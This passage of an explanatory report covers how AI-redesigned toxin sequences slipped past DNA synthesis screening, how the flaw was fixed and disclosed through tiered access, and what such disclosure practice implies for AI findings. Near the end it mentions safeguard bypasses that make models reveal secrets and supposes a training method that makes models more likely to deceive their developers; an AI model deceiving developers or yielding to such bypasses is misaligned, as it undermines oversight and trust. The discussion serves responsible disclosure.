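| Within about two weeks | Screening companies made the first repairs | The makers of the main screening programs |
| About July 2024 | The team shared the flaw and the repairs | DNA companies in an international consortium |
| December 2024 | The team posted a preprint without the most sensitive details | Everyone |
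| October 2025 | *Science* published a fuller paper | Everyone, with some data available only on request |

At first, some tools missed every redesigned version of ricin. The team then tested more than 70,000 redesigned sequences based on 72 toxins and viral proteins, and one tool caught only about 23% of them. After the repairs, the tools caught 72% on average, according to Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reported that they caught an average of 97% of the sequences that computer predictions rated more likely to work. Many of the sequences the tools still missed would probably have been useless to an attacker.

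The flaw may also have been less dangerous than it first looked. In a later laboratory study, researchers used harmless proteins as stand-ins and found that current design tools may not be good enough to make proteins that both work and escape the repaired software. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four repaired tools a harder test. Two did well without changes, and newer versions of the others improved. The researchers still expect this kind of screening to become less effective as AI improves. Better software also doesn't help with the DNA companies that do not screen orders at all.

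### Deciding what to publish

The repairs took far less time than the debate over publication. Wittmann said in a Microsoft podcast that the team wrote and expanded its paper within a few months, then spent 18 months to two years working out how to release it. Some of the experts they consulted wanted full disclosure so that people could build defences, while others thought nobody should ever share such information because the consequences of misuse could be so terrible.

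The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague to reproduce. In response, the team gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, and endowed a fund to pay for looking after it. This arrangement was close to what the bird flu board had asked for in 2012.

IBBIS sorts the material into three tiers, from least to most sensitive: the redesigned sequences, the sequences with a record of which ones the software caught, and the code. The authors set the tiers by asking how much easier each item would make an attacker's work, compared with what was already public. Applicants give their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Microsoft's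 *When AI Meets Biology* adds that IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and that another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

The system is fairer to people without a university post because applicants with no recognised affiliation can explain why they have none, and rejected applicants receive the committee's reasons and can reply. Figures on how many people have applied and how long they waited would be useful.

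The arrangement controls who gets dangerous material after publication. Before publication, the team relied on Horvitz's contacts, so its success is weak evidence of what would have happened if an unknown graduate student had made the same finding.

### Who must report, and who can

American reporting rules mostly apply to institutions. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that laboratories that keep certain dangerous germs and toxins must by law register with the government, as must the people with access to them. They must also report thefts, losses and releases.

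A separate federal policy covers dual-use research, which people could use for harm as well as good. The government issued the first version on March 29, 2012, the day the bird flu board began its second review. Under the version that took effect in May 2025, scientists at institutions with federal funding must tell their institution about certain risky experiments, and the institution must tell the funding agency. But the day before it took effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. They missed the deadline, so scientists need to check which rules apply to their grants. NIH has also drafted a biosafety policy to replace its guidelines on genetic engineering, and has asked for feedback in its *Request for Comment*.

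A university researcher who is unsure about a result can usually ask a member of staff responsible for dual-use research. An unaffiliated person has nobody assigned to answer. Apart from the FBI, which is for immediate threats, the best place to try is probably IBBIS, whose technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, has invited podcast listeners with similar problems to get in touch. That invitation is not a staffed reporting service. Alexanian also wants IBBIS to help AI developers warn the people who must respond to a discovery before it is published.

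*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) says that even AI companies have no established way to exchange information about biological risks with the US government. Export laws can make it legally safer for them to say nothing. Hersman proposes a classified centre where companies and intelligence agencies would assess information hazards together. The centre could check a finding against secret intelligence, which IBBIS cannot do, but an outsider would still need someone with access to submit it.

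### The hotline that nobody seems to have built

Secrecy has also made it hard for newcomers to biosecurity to learn what they may discuss. One member of the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on extreme biological risks, complained on the movement's forum that senior people disagreed about which information was hazardous and could not easily explain their judgements without spreading it. As a result, the member wrote, junior people deferred to them and kept to a short list of approved projects.

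Secrecy also made it hard to argue for those projects. One popular proposal was to stockpile protective equipment. Powered respirators for 80 million people, or 1% of the world's population, would cost $40 billion at $500 each and last about five years. To justify that expense, advocates would have to explain which future germs would make ordinary masks inadequate, but they felt unable to discuss this. A sympathetic professor said he could not see how people expected to solve a problem whose nature they couldn't talk about.

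The author suggested a manual, a hotline and a private online forum. The manual would be cautious, but clear enough that people wouldn't avoid harmless subjects. The hotline would be a trusted person whom newcomers could text at any time to ask whether something was hazardous and where, if anywhere, they could discuss it. A grantmaker at another funder replied that much of the field's secrecy had other causes, such as lack of time and worries about donors and publicity, and that funders could fix some of those.

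Nobody seems to have built the proposed hotline. The closest thing is probably the contact form that a member of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team offered to people worried about new threats. The hotline would have needed experienced people to staff it, and its proposer had already complained that Open Philanthropy's staff had too little time. When looking for readers for a private AI research hub, porby met the same difficulty. A rota might have helped, since ten experts each taking five weeks a year could keep the line open for 50 weeks without anyone having to make it their job.

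### What carries over to AI

Few laboratories could have done the bird flu experiments safely, and both groups depended on NIH for money. When NIH agreed that publication should be delayed, the scientists and journals had strong reasons to listen. Someone who tests a training idea on a home computer has no such funder. Repeating a virus experiment also takes skilled staff, a secure laboratory and often months of work, while a competent programmer might try a new order of training texts the same afternoon they read about it.

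Biology also has a physical stage at which someone can intervene. A toxin design harms nobody until somebody makes the toxin, and most people who want to make it have to order DNA. The closest equivalent for a training idea is the large computing cluster needed to use it at full scale. Companies that rent out such clusters could check their customers, but someone using a safeguard bypass needs only an ordinary account.

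These differences make a long debate about publication much riskier in AI. Suppose others would find the same thing at a rate of 0.1 per month. After 18 months, roughly the shortest time the DNA screening team spent deciding what to publish, the chance that nobody else had found it would be only 17%. At 0.5 per month, it would be about 1 in 8,000. A coordinator for AI would therefore have to choose its reviewers, write its confidentiality agreements and define its tiers before the first serious report arrived.

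The mirror life group's practice of asking experts to prove it wrong would transfer well to AI, because it takes little effort and catches mistakes early. It would work best for capability findings. Immunologists could discuss whether the body would detect a mirror bacterium without learning how to make one, and hospital managers could similarly discuss whether they would notice forged records without seeing the prompts that produced them. The practice suits training ideas less well, because experts often need to know the method to assess them.

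The use of harmless stand-ins should also carry over from biosecurity to AI. A tester could give a model a made-up password, tell it to keep the password secret, and see whether a bypass makes the model reveal it. This could weed out many false claims without producing anything harmful, though it would not prove that the bypass works on dangerous subjects.

Mirror life also suggests an exception to the usual case for keeping capability ideas quiet. Suppose an outsider discovers that a popular way to make training cheaper also makes models more likely to deceive their developers. The people most likely to cause harm are developers who use the method without knowing about this risk, so the outsider should warn them, and fairly widely. The warning should come quickly because the method is already in use, whereas a warning about mirror bacteria could safely come a decade early.

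In an online argument about a hypothetical recipe for a pandemic virus, one participant wanted to give health authorities 90 days before publishing, as with a software flaw. Another asked how publishing would help if there was still no defence by then, and the first eventually conceded that the wait might last decades. IBBIS's approach of releasing material when the risk falls suits a dangerous AI training method better than a fixed deadline does.

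The bird flu board wanted scientists to identify dual-use problems early in their research, because many people may already know the result by the time a paper is ready to publish. An outsider with a training idea can often follow this advice, since they may not have run the experiment yet. A channel should therefore accept questions about work that hasn't started, including whether to do it.
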